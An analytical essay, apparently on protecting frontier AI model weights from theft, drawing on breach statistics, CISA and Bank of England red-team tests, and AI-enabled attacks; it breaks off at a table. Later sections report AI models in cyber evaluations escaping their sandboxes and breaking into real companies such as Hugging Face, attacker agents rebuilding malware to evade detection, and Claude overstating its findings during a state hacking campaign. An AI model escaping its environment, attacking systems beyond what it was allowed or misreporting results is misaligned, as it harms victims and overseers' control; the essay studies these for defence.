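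Stealing the key was more like stealing weights than stealing the emails was, because the attackers copied a valuable secret and Microsoft didn't notice. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how they got it. Nine months later it still didn't know how or when they had stolen the key, and it lacked the logs to find out. It suspected a link to the same group's 2021 intrusion but had no direct evidence. If that suspicion is right, the attackers had the key for about two years before anyone else knew.

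Microsoft could make the stolen key useless once it knew about the theft, and the attackers soon went back to sending fraudulent emails to try to regain access. The board also found that the key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its old keys. Developers can't cancel stolen weights or make them expire. A developer with similar gaps in its logs might not even know whether a foreign state already had its model.

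## What breach statistics show

FireEye took about four months to notice the SolarWinds intruders, and the US State Department took a month to notice Storm-0558. These famous cases may not be typical. The two best-known annual reports on breaches cover far more intrusions, though neither is a random sample.

### Two annual reports

*M-Trends 2026* draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies call in when they suspect a break-in. It covers targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

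The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), from the American telecoms company Verizon, has a broader scope. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents in the year to 31 October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers, and Verizon's team adds cases that are already public. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. It counts as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

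### How intruders got in

The reports support the first premise of the defender's dilemma, that there are very many ways in. Software flaws were the most common, accounting for 32 per cent of the intrusions in which Mandiant could identify a way in and 31 per cent of the comparable breaches in Verizon's data. The rest of Mandiant's intrusions were spread fairly evenly across many routes, including deceptive phone calls (11 per cent), access inherited from an earlier intruder (10), stolen passwords (9), malicious websites (8), email (6), insiders (6) and other organisations' systems (5). A company with flawless software would still be exposed to the routes used in about two-thirds of these intrusions.

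The statistics also support the second premise, that the defender cannot close every way in. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, which any company should fix first. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of those in their systems in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. One reason is that the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. In every year Verizon examined, 60 to 70 per cent of cases were still open after a week, which Verizon suggests may be close to a limit on how fast organisations can work.

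Faster patching would not be enough. According to *M-Trends 2026*, a blog post that accompanied Mandiant's report, attackers started using a flaw about seven days before its patch came out, on average (Kutscher, 2026).

Verizon's most quoted figure this year is that 48 per cent of breaches involved a third party, up from 30 per cent. It is easy to misread as meaning that half of all intruders came in through a hacked supplier. Verizon counts three different situations:

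- a flaw or hidden malicious code in software the victim had bought
- a break-in at a supplier that held the victim's data, or misuse of the victim's account there
- a break-in at a supplier that had a connection to the victim's network, or passwords for it

Most breaches that begin with a software flaw fall into the first group, so much of the 48 per cent overlaps with the 31 per cent above. Mandiant's 5 per cent covers only intruders who used one organisation's accounts or infrastructure to reach another. An AI company can avoid some of this risk by keeping its weights away from suppliers, but it will still have to use some software written by others.

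### Fifteen years of dwell time

The intruder's dilemma depends on detection, which is usually measured by dwell time. For each year, this table gives the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations and the share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Found by the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | 33% |
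| 2014 | 205 | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The fall in the median from 416 days to 14 may overstate how much defenders have improved. Since 2015 the median has fallen by nine-tenths, but the share of intrusions that victims found for themselves has moved up and down without much of a trend. In 2025, victims found 52 per cent of intrusions themselves, outsiders such as police forces and security companies alerted them to 34 per cent, and the attackers alerted them to the other 14 per cent.

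### Ransomware ends its own dwell time

Ransomware attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand money to restore them, so they have to reveal themselves to get paid. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Dwell time in those cases mostly measures how long the criminals wanted to stay hidden.

A few more ransomware cases can sharply lower the median time to detection. Suppose an investigator handles five ransomware cases in a year, each discovered after five days, and six espionage cases, each discovered after 120 days. The median is 120 days. If the next year brings seven ransomware cases and six espionage cases, with the same detection times, the median drops to five days, although victims are no better at detecting espionage.

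This happened to some extent in the real figures. SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* noted that in Mandiant's 2021 data, ransomware in the Americas, Europe, the Middle East and Africa had a median dwell time of four days, while 8 per cent of all intrusions lasted more than a year and a half. According to Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024), ransomware is a likely reason the overall median fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023, when ransomware's share of incidents rose from 18 to 23 per cent.

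But ransomware can't explain the whole decline. It made up only 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and 59 per cent of the other intrusions were discovered within 30 days. Attackers revealed themselves in only 10 per cent of non-ransomware cases, for example by threatening to publish stolen data. Intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 32 per cent of the total in 2018 to about 12 per cent in 2025, or 13 per cent excluding ransomware. Detection has therefore probably improved, at least against ordinary attackers.

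Ransom notes also make it harder to tell how quickly outsiders notice an intrusion. SecurityWeek pointed out that Mandiant used to count a note from the attacker as an external notification. Mandiant now lists attackers separately, but in its latest report the median dwell time for external notifications still rises from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave a 2024 median of 26 days when an outside organisation notified the victim and five when the attacker did. If the 11 days combines the two, outsiders were about as slow in both years and the rise comes mostly from the change of definition.

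### Spies stay for months

In cases that Mandiant judged to be espionage, the median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days, close to the four months of the SolarWinds case. The median was also 122 days for North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false identities, several of whom went unnoticed for more than a year. According to Kutscher, criminals work for immediate impact, while spies and insiders try to stay as long as they can.

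The figure is much higher for BRICKSTORM, a campaign that Google described in September 2025 and named after its malware. Mandiant suspects that the group responsible has links to China, and puts the average dwell time at 393 days. An average is not comparable with a median, because a few intrusions lasting several years can raise it, but 393 days is still a very long time. The intruders favoured equipment that does not run ordinary security software. Many victims kept their logs for only 90 days, so when they found the intruder they could no longer tell how the intrusion had begun.

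In October 2025, the American networking company F5 disclosed that a state-backed intruder had gained long-term access to its systems and stolen source code. This is more like stealing weights than most espionage is, because source code is also valuable intellectual property that a company expects to keep on its own systems. However, source code is usually far smaller than weights, so it is quicker to copy.

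If the chance of detection were the same every day, a median dwell time of 122 days would imply a daily chance of roughly 0.6 per cent. Copying a terabyte at ten megabits per second takes about nine days, so the victim would have only a 5 per cent chance of discovering the intruder before the copy was complete. If transfers were limited to one megabit per second, copying would take 93 days and the chance would rise to 41 per cent. A 20 per cent daily chance would mean a median dwell time of about three days, far shorter than is typical for espionage victims.

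This is probably too pessimistic for a company that watches its outgoing traffic, because moving a terabyte is easier to notice than reading email. But it suggests that an egress limit needs dedicated monitoring, not just general vigilance.

### Intrusions nobody found

These figures include only intrusions that somebody discovered. They omit the spies who were never caught, who are presumably better at hiding than those who were.

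Some hidden intruders enter the statistics only by luck. Scott Runnells of Mandiant told SecurityWeek that clients quite often call the firm about a noisy intruder, such as one using their computers to mine cryptocurrency. Its investigators then find a stealthier one in the same network. In 2021, a quarter of the environments Mandiant examined contained more than one group of attackers.

Counting undiscovered intrusions could change the median a great deal. If a fifth of intrusions were never discovered, the median for all intrusions would be the time by which 62.5 per cent of the discovered ones had been found. In Mandiant's 2025 data, that is slightly more than a month, not 14 days. If two-fifths were never discovered, the median would be between one and six months. If more than half were never discovered, there would be no median time to discovery. Nobody knows which of these shares is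 closest to the truth for state espionage.

Even the discovered intrusions may have lasted longer than reported. Investigators date an intrusion from the earliest evidence they can find, so if the logs from the first months are gone, they may date it too late. Mandiant describes one suspected state group that removed records of its activity and stayed hidden for several years. The intruder's dilemma depends on each step leaving traces. Each step may well do so, but the traces are useful only if someone looks at them before the intruder or the company deletes them.

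Mandiant's long cases also count against the assumption that defenders know their networks better than intruders do. Its investigators often find that a client has no complete list of its equipment, and the unlisted devices tend to be the ones nobody monitors.

### Attempts nobody counted

Failed attempts are mostly missing too. A company that stops an intruder within an hour has little reason to hire Mandiant, and Verizon doesn't count an email blocked by a filter as a breach. Leaving these attempts out makes defenders look worse than they are, while leaving out undiscovered intrusions makes them look better. Nobody knows the size of either group, so we can't correct for both.

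Calculating an attacker's chance of success requires counting the failures too. Ten thefts might follow 20 attempts or 20,000, which would lead to opposite conclusions about the fourth premise of the defender's dilemma, that attempts take few resources and an attacker can keep trying. Verizon's 31,000 incidents and 22,000 breaches do not give a success rate of about 70 per cent, because the other 9,000 incidents are not failed thefts. Many attacks, such as those that flood a website with traffic, never aimed to take data. Only controlled tests, in which the number of attempts is known, can provide a real rate.

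The statistics do bear on the fifth premise, that getting in amounts to getting the asset. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40 per cent of its 2025 investigations, so many intruders apparently left without data. But the figure is a minimum, because evidence disappears, and some of the intruders never wanted data. It also counts minor thefts, and in many cases the attackers took passwords and information about the network, which help them go further but are not their final goal.

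No published figure gives the number of steps an intruder had to take or the chance of detection at each step. These reports therefore do little to test the assumption that reaching a valuable target takes many steps, or the formula that multiplies the chances across stages.

There is a little evidence on whether a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Hutchins and colleagues argued that attackers reuse their tools and so become recognisable. Mandiant encountered 288 groups in 2025 and had started tracking 205 of them only that year, which suggests that defenders often face someone they don't recognise. But some of those 205 may be groups it already knew under another name, because Mandiant treats activity as a separate cluster until it is certain who is behind it, according to SecurityWeek.

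### Whose breaches get counted

Ransomware accounts for 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data but 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. The definitions differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how each organisation gets its cases. Verizon collects data in bulk on ransomware gangs and large extortion campaigns, whereas Mandiant's clients wanted, and could afford, a specialist investigation.

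Espionage's share rose in Mandiant's data but fell in Verizon's. Spy groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, double their share a year earlier. In Verizon's data, espionage was a motive in 13 per cent of breaches, according to a summary in Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026*. The figure in the previous edition was 17 per cent, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

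The decline in Verizon's figure is probably misleading. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches, so 17 per cent was at most about 2,070 cases. In the new edition, Verizon knew the motive for 18,175 breaches, and 13 per cent of those is about 2,360. Espionage cases therefore increased, but other cases increased faster, partly because Verizon had new contributors and was collecting more data in bulk. State-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15 per cent of the breaches with a known type of outside attacker. None of these percentages measures a company's chance of being spied on.

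Few of the victims had defences as strong as those an AI company could put around its weights. In one set of cloud data that Verizon used, 37 per cent of organisations had an administrator account with no second login factor. A company that keeps its weights on a few isolated servers, limits outgoing data and requires two people to approve access should do considerably better than these averages.

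Few of the victims in breach statistics owned anything that a major state would want as much as a frontier model. An attacker who gives up on a hospital after a week may keep trying to breach an AI company for years. The statistics therefore reflect less determined attackers as well as weaker defences, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report stated that there was no confirmed public case of someone stealing a frontier developer's weights as of December 2025. That still appears true in December 2026. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission did not take its weights, and the Meta and Mistral leaks came from copies the companies had shared.

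The record is too short to prove much. The past three years at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google add up to nine company-years. If each company had a 10 per cent risk of theft every year, and announced every theft, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of seeing none. The annual risk would have to be about 28 per cent for that chance to fall to 5 per cent.

The defences may have worked. That is believable against criminals and amateurs, but less so against the best state attackers if OpenAI and Anthropic are only at about SL3, a rating Anthropic disputes.

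States may also have had little need to steal weights so far. Models go out of date quickly, and a government can get part of a model's value by distilling it or stealing the techniques behind it. Mandiant now lists distillation among the threats to valuable models. I find limited need a more convincing explanation for the lack of known thefts than strong defences, but a less reassuring one, because the need could grow with the next model.

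A theft could also have gone unnoticed, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Even the espionage intrusions that were detected had lasted a median of four months, and the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed undetected for more than a year on average. The absence of news of a theft as of December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none happened that year.

A developer may also know of a theft and have kept quiet. Laws that require companies to announce breaches mostly cover personal data, not model weights. Investors and customers would react badly to the news, and a government might ask for silence while it investigated. But companies do sometimes disclose such thefts, as F5 did when its source code was stolen, and a secret this big would be hard to keep for long. I therefore think an undetected theft is more likely than a concealed one.

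The lack of any public report of a stolen frontier model is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and someone would notice. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent estimate that criminals have stolen a frontier model, and think there is a 90 per cent chance that the public would know by now if they had. The lack of reports should then lower our estimate to about 9 per cent. A state would use its copy in secret. If there were only a 20 per cent chance that the public would have learned of a state's theft, the lack of reports would lower the same starting estimate only to about 44 per cent.

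## What red-team exercises show

Unlike breach statistics, red-team exercises include intrusions that defenders miss, because the testers know an attack took place. The testers can also record each action that the defenders could have spotted. Few organisations publish these results, but the published ones are the closest thing to measured detection rates.

### How a test works

Suppose an AI company hires a red team, tells it which model weights to target, gives it three months and forbids it to damage anything. The company's leadership knows about the test, but the security staff don't. Near the end, the red team sets off security alerts on purpose to see whether anyone responds.

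CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, tests organisations that run critical infrastructure in much the same way. The organisation asks for the test, and a few of its staff, called trusted agents, know about it and choose the targets. In the first phase, the red team tries to reach those targets unnoticed. In the second, it takes 13 conspicuous actions, such as sending a gigabyte of fake sensitive data to an outside computer, and records how the organisation reacts.

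Defenders who see something odd can ask whether it is part of the test, a process testers call deconfliction. If they ask, the red team learns that someone has noticed its activity. If nobody asks, that is weaker evidence that the activity went unnoticed, because staff sometimes notice things and don't ask.

CISA can also test federal agencies without warning. In these SILENTSHIELD assessments, the red team imitates nation-state hackers for several months, then works with the defenders to improve their detection.

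### How far the testers got

The table compares three of CISA's tests.

| Published | Host | Length | Reached its targets? | What defenders noticed while the team was hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Large infrastructure organisation | 3 months | No | Nothing, as far as CISA knows |
| July 2024 | Large federal agency | 8 months, including 3 working with the defenders | Yes | Some tools and traffic, with no effective response |
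| November 2024 | Infrastructure organisation | About 3 months | Some of them | Much of the activity in one part of the network, after a tip from CISA |

The first organisation had strong outer defences. CISA (2023) reports that the red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses and had to deceive employees instead. The red team then took over the system that manages logins and moved between sites, but never got into either of its two target servers. A request for a second login factor stopped it at one, and it ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other.

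The organisation's barriers therefore worked even though its alarms did not. This supports the intruder's dilemma's claim that an attacker has to get through every step, but not its claim about detection. CISA also thought the untried plan looked viable, so a few more weeks might have changed the result.

The federal agency did much worse. In the test that CISA published in July 2024, the red team took over one part of the network through a flaw the agency had left unpatched for three months. It couldn't reach the main Windows network from there, but it got in separately by deceiving an employee. It eventually controlled the whole Windows network, including the agency's most critical systems, and then entered a partner organisation's network. The sensitive servers it reached had no noticeable extra protection, whereas in the first test the target servers were on separate networks and their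 administrators used better protected computers.

The third test, in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, had mixed results. The red team took over a central login server about two weeks after getting in and reached several sensitive systems, but it never found a route to the network that held the industrial equipment.

### Alerts that nobody followed up

At the federal agency, security software detected and quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the one it had used to deceive the employee. An alarm alone was not enough to stop the attack on the Windows network, because reading these alerts was not always part of the agency's daily routine.

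System administrators in the other part of the network also noticed something strange and investigated it for weeks without telling the security team. The red team could see them searching and re-established its access. CISA had told the agency's trusted agents about the unpatched flaw soon after using it, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. After five months, CISA stopped waiting and told the security team about the test.

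One of the red team's programs had a bug that sent eight gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. A terabyte of model weights is 125 times as much. If the afternoon lasted five hours, a thief copying around the clock at that rate could take a terabyte in about 26 days, and nothing in the test suggests that the agency would have noticed.

The infrastructure organisations had similar trouble. In the November 2024 test, security software blocked the red team's first attempt to get in and raised an alert, which nobody read. Another alert should have gone off when the red team created a powerful new account, but someone had disabled it. After staff turned it back on, the red team repeated the action and the alert worked.

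In the February 2023 test, ten of the 13 deliberately conspicuous actions produced no reaction, including the transfer of a gigabyte of fake sensitive data. In the other three cases, the organisation isolated one computer and sent it for forensic examination, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack.

### The best defence of the three

None of the three tests was a clear win for the defenders, but the organisation in the November 2024 test came closest. After CISA told it about the weakness the red team had used, its staff began looking for intruders. A week later they formally declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed much of the red team's access, until it had a lasting presence on only four computers. The red team spent a lot of time rebuilding its access, so it took longer to reach many of the sensitive systems.

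The red team still reached some of its targets. Eventually the trusted agents and the red team agreed that the defenders should stop blocking it and only watch, so that the test could continue. Nobody knows whether the defenders would otherwise have driven the red team out.

These defenders knew how staff normally used one powerful credential, so they could spot logins at unusual times and of unusual lengths. Their workstations also ran two security products, and the red team knew about only one. The other stopped the attempt to get in through employees. This is modest evidence that defenders know their own network better than intruders do, and that using barriers from different suppliers helps.

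The tip from CISA probably helped the staff most, and a real intruder would not have given them one. The staff found much of the red team's activity on Linux computers but almost none on Windows computers. Some older machines had no monitoring software, and the red team stayed on them undetected for months.

Detection also came late. The trusted agents confirmed that the defenders had discovered the red team on an important management server a week after the team had proved that it controlled sensitive systems. Evicting a real attacker would have required shutting down that server, interrupting hundreds of other systems.

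When the red team tried to send out a gigabyte of fake data, the organisation's systems probably blocked the first attempt. The second succeeded, and the defenders cut off the computer hours later. That could have been soon enough to stop the theft of a terabyte of weights, which would take 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second.

The published tests may make defenders look worse than they are. CISA publishes these accounts for their lessons, and a test that defenders end on the first day probably offers fewer. But CISA also says that few defenders can quickly secure and monitor the login system once a red team reaches it, so defenders probably don't often win quickly in the unpublished tests.

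### Banks and the Pentagon

British regulators run a similar programme, called CBEST, on the live systems of banks, insurers and other important financial firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) reports 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test. This somewhat supports the claim that an attack on a valuable target takes many steps, though testers may have tried several routes or repeated tactics.

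If a firm had even a 5 per cent chance of catching the testers at each of 36 independent steps, it would catch them about 84 per cent of the time. The Bank says that some firms had poorly tuned monitoring, which made early detection harder, and that some were weak at detecting data theft. It does not say how often or how quickly firms caught the testers, or how many teams reached their final goal.

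The firms also rated their own threat intelligence, meaning their ability to gather and use information about likely attackers, and on average exceeded their targets in every area. Threat intelligence is not the same as detection, but the contrast between these favorable ratings and the test results is a reason to trust tests over self-assessment.

The Pentagon's test office carried out more than 50 cyber assessments in the 2018 fiscal year and found that military red teams still lagged behind the most advanced attackers, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers the American government. The teams may have improved since then, but the office now has less capacity to check. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found staff cuts since May 2025 have limited the office's oversight. If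 the gap remains, a major state might still breach a system that withstands a military red team.

### Anthropic's Slack

In October 2026 Cathedral, an American start-up that sells AI security tools, disclosed that its AI agents had taken under 12 hours to find a way into some internal systems at Anthropic, a company that holds frontier model weights. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays the *Washington Post*'s account of Cathedral's draft report and Anthropic's response.

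Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in third-party business software that other companies also use. It reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

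The 12 hours may understate how hard the break-in was. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. If so, Anthropic did better than any of CISA's three hosts. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done, so neither side's account is complete or disinterested.

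The exercise is good evidence that a capable attacker can get into some part of a frontier AI company, but much weaker evidence about whether that attacker could reach the weights. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and there is no public evidence that it tried to reach the weights. The separation between business systems and weights may have held, or Cathedral may not have tested it.

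The Slack messages are more relevant to algorithmic insights than to weights, because employees routinely discuss those insights in writing. A thief can read a valuable message in seconds, so cutting off access the same day may be too late. The same response could be fast enough to protect weights if the network has a tight egress limit, since only about 11 per cent of a terabyte can leave in a day at ten megabits per second.

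Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft for the *Post*. He thought the findings were serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said outside software connected to company systems was a problem everywhere. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #192* that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had broken into OpenAI.

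### Why a real attack could go differently

Red teams face limits that a state does not. CISA's teams had between three and eight months, whereas RAND allows a year for a standard operation by a leading state and several years for a top-priority one. A red team can't bribe or blackmail employees, and it can't secretly tamper with a supplier's products. It also has to report dangerous flaws it finds, which gives the defenders clues. These limits suggest that a state would do better than the testers did.

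But red teams also have advantages. They have much less to lose than a state if they are discovered, and they can get help from the host. In the November 2024 test, the trusted agents told the red team which parts of the network held its targets. The most common CBEST scenarios include a malicious insider and a compromised supplier, and testers often begin these with access the host has given them. Starting with access is a fair way to test the later stages of an attack, but it can't show how likely an attacker is to reach them.

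The results also depend on which organisation is tested. A federal agency that takes more than two weeks to install an urgent patch is a poor guide to how a well-run AI company would protect a few isolated servers, where unusual activity should be easier to recognise because few people need access. The agency is a better guide to the rest of the company, which has many laptops, business applications and neglected accounts.

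Defenders who regularly catch red teams can still miss attackers who use other methods. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching their own internal testers, who relied on particular methods. CISA's team used different ones and got past nearly all of their detection. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between assessments, partly for this reason. An AI company that always hires the same red team may get good at catching that team but miss most others.

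### Is one alarm enough?

How often defenders reacted to CISA's conspicuous actions gives a rough detection rate. The table shows what each rate would mean for an attack with seven independent stages.

| Test and what counts as detection | Detected | Attempts that get through seven stages |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023, any reaction | 3 of 13 | 16% |
| February 2023, organisation isolated and examined a computer | 1 of 13 | 57% |
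| November 2024, staff took action | About 4 of 12 | 6% |

The last row has 12 results because CISA combined two of the 13 actions. It leaves out purely automatic responses, such as software removing a malicious file.

These samples are so small that a true detection rate anywhere from about 5 to 54 per cent could plausibly produce three reactions to 13 actions. The share of attempts getting through would then range from 70 per cent at the low end to less than 1 per cent at the high end. The rates probably also overstate how often defenders would catch a careful intruder, since the red team wanted them to notice these actions. While the red team was hiding in the February 2023 test, the organisation apparently detected none of the ten kinds of higher-risk activity that CISA said it could have detected.

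The 6 per cent figure is also probably much too low for an intruder who stayed on the Windows side, where the defenders in that test saw very little.

One alarm is enough to stop an intrusion only if someone follows it up. The federal agency had quarantined tools used in the intrusion, its administrators were suspicious, and CISA had warned it about the flaw, but the intrusion continued. Monitoring more stages would not have helped much while nobody followed up the alerts.

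Following up alerts is a cheaper way to improve security than rebuilding a network. After CISA helped the agency make reading alerts part of its daily work, the security staff began to spot new attempts to move through the network, though by then they knew a red team was there.

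## What AI adds to attack and defence

In one of CISA's tests, the red team took about two weeks to get from its foothold to a central login server. In 2026, criminals using AI went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The targets may have been very different, but the gap is large enough to justify asking which parts of the two dilemmas AI changes.

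AI could affect at least five things: the price of an attempt, the number of attempts, the speed of an intrusion relative to the response, the chance of detection at each step, and the supply of unfixed flaws. It doesn't shift all five in the attacker's favour.

### Cheaper attempts, and more of them

In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

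Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says this way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. One espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations included two Chinese undergraduates. A lone French-speaking activist attacked political parties, think tanks and media outlets for a month using AI accounts stolen from customers, who paid for the computing.

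AI makes RAND's attacker classes harder to apply, because they are based partly on headcount. Ten people directing many AI agents may now do technical work that used to take a hundred, but they still don't have a state's spies, wiretaps or patience.

The case closest to weight theft involved a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen approaches, all of which failed, although it stole credentials from at least one AI supplier. Attempts that take little effort help an attacker who will accept any victim, but they helped this group much less against the target it wanted most. The case is limited evidence, however, because the attacker was a criminal group and the account comes from the company it failed to breach.

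The formula from the intruder's dilemma shows how extra attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If an attack has seven independent stages and a 40 per cent chance of detection at each, the attacker has about a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 94 per cent chance in 100. To bring the chance over 100 attempts back down to 25 per cent, the defender has to raise detection at every stage from 40 to about 57 per cent, which is hard but not absurd. Better detection won't be enough if a shared weakness disables every alarm in one attempt in ten, because an attacker who makes 100 attempts is almost certain to get at least one with no working alarms.

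### Hours instead of weeks

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, carried out the three-hour takeover. In another intrusion, they stole data in bulk from a software company within hours of first gaining access. A third victim, a technology provider, lost more than a terabyte. Criminals can evidently move files as large as some models' weights out of an ordinary company.

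Typical detection is far too slow for this. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days, and even a good security team may take hours to investigate an alert.

AI speeds up the search for the weights but not their transfer through a limited connection. Suppose an intruder used to need two weeks to reach a terabyte of weights and now needs three hours. With an egress limit of one gigabit per second, the whole theft now takes about five hours instead of about two weeks. With a limit of ten megabits per second, it takes a little over nine days instead of 23. Against a fast intruder, a tight egress limit may be nearly the only remaining source of delay.

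### Quieter tools, noisier intruders

AI weakens the argument, made by Hutchins and colleagues, that each failed attack makes the next one easier to recognise because attackers reuse their tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt it when they did. Replacing a tool had become routine for this group, though it is supposed to be a lot of work under Bianco's pyramid of pain.

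Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and that attackers can stay ahead of new detections "at least in theory". But its argument concerns detection that looks for known software. A thief with new tools still has to open the weight files and send out an enormous amount of data, and a defender can watch for both.

AI agents can also take so many actions that they become much easier to detect. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze. If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm that someone follows up, an intruder who takes 10,000 actions has a 63 per cent chance of being caught,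 compared with 1 per cent for one who takes 100.

An attacker's noise helps defenders only if they connect the signals it produces. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority soon enough. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI system that sorts alerts eventually linked the signals and flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days.

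They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. An AI company can use its own models for this, but its suppliers and partners should probably have a model they can run themselves ready before they need it.

When attackers use a model through its developer's service, the developer may also notice them. Anthropic detected the campaigns in its report this way and closed the accounts. Human-run intrusions lack this extra chance of detection, which requires nothing from the victim. Attackers can avoid it by running a downloadable model themselves, as a state trying to steal weights presumably would.

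### The NSA and Mythos

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official said that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

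Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the incident was a red-team test of the government's own networks, not an outside attack. Shashank Joshi, whose *Economist* article spread Warner's remark, later said that reading the remark literally would be a mistake. He thought the result surely depended on using other tools alongside Mythos, under very particular conditions.

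If even the official's version is right, the test supports the first premise of the defender's dilemma, because some of the most closely guarded networks in the world had flaws that a model could find in an afternoon. The test is much weaker evidence about theft, because nobody has said publicly what access the testers started with, how many steps they needed or whether the networks' defenders were trying to detect them. Classified networks are usually cut off from the internet, so the testers may well have started inside.

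### Models that broke into real companies

AI developers test how well their models can hack by giving them exercises in a sealed environment, often with the usual safeguards turned off. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models in such tests had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems, which neither developer had intended.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the break-in at Hugging Face to Saturday 11 through Monday 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and cut it off, then announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, 11 days after its models had regained access to the internet, and OpenAI connected this to the break-in the next day.

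OpenAI staff saw earlier warnings but did too little about them, much as in CISA's test of a federal agency. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, staff removed some of the models' access. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

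OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The review missed a fourth incident, a single run from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

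| Victim | When it happened | When the developer found out | Did the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
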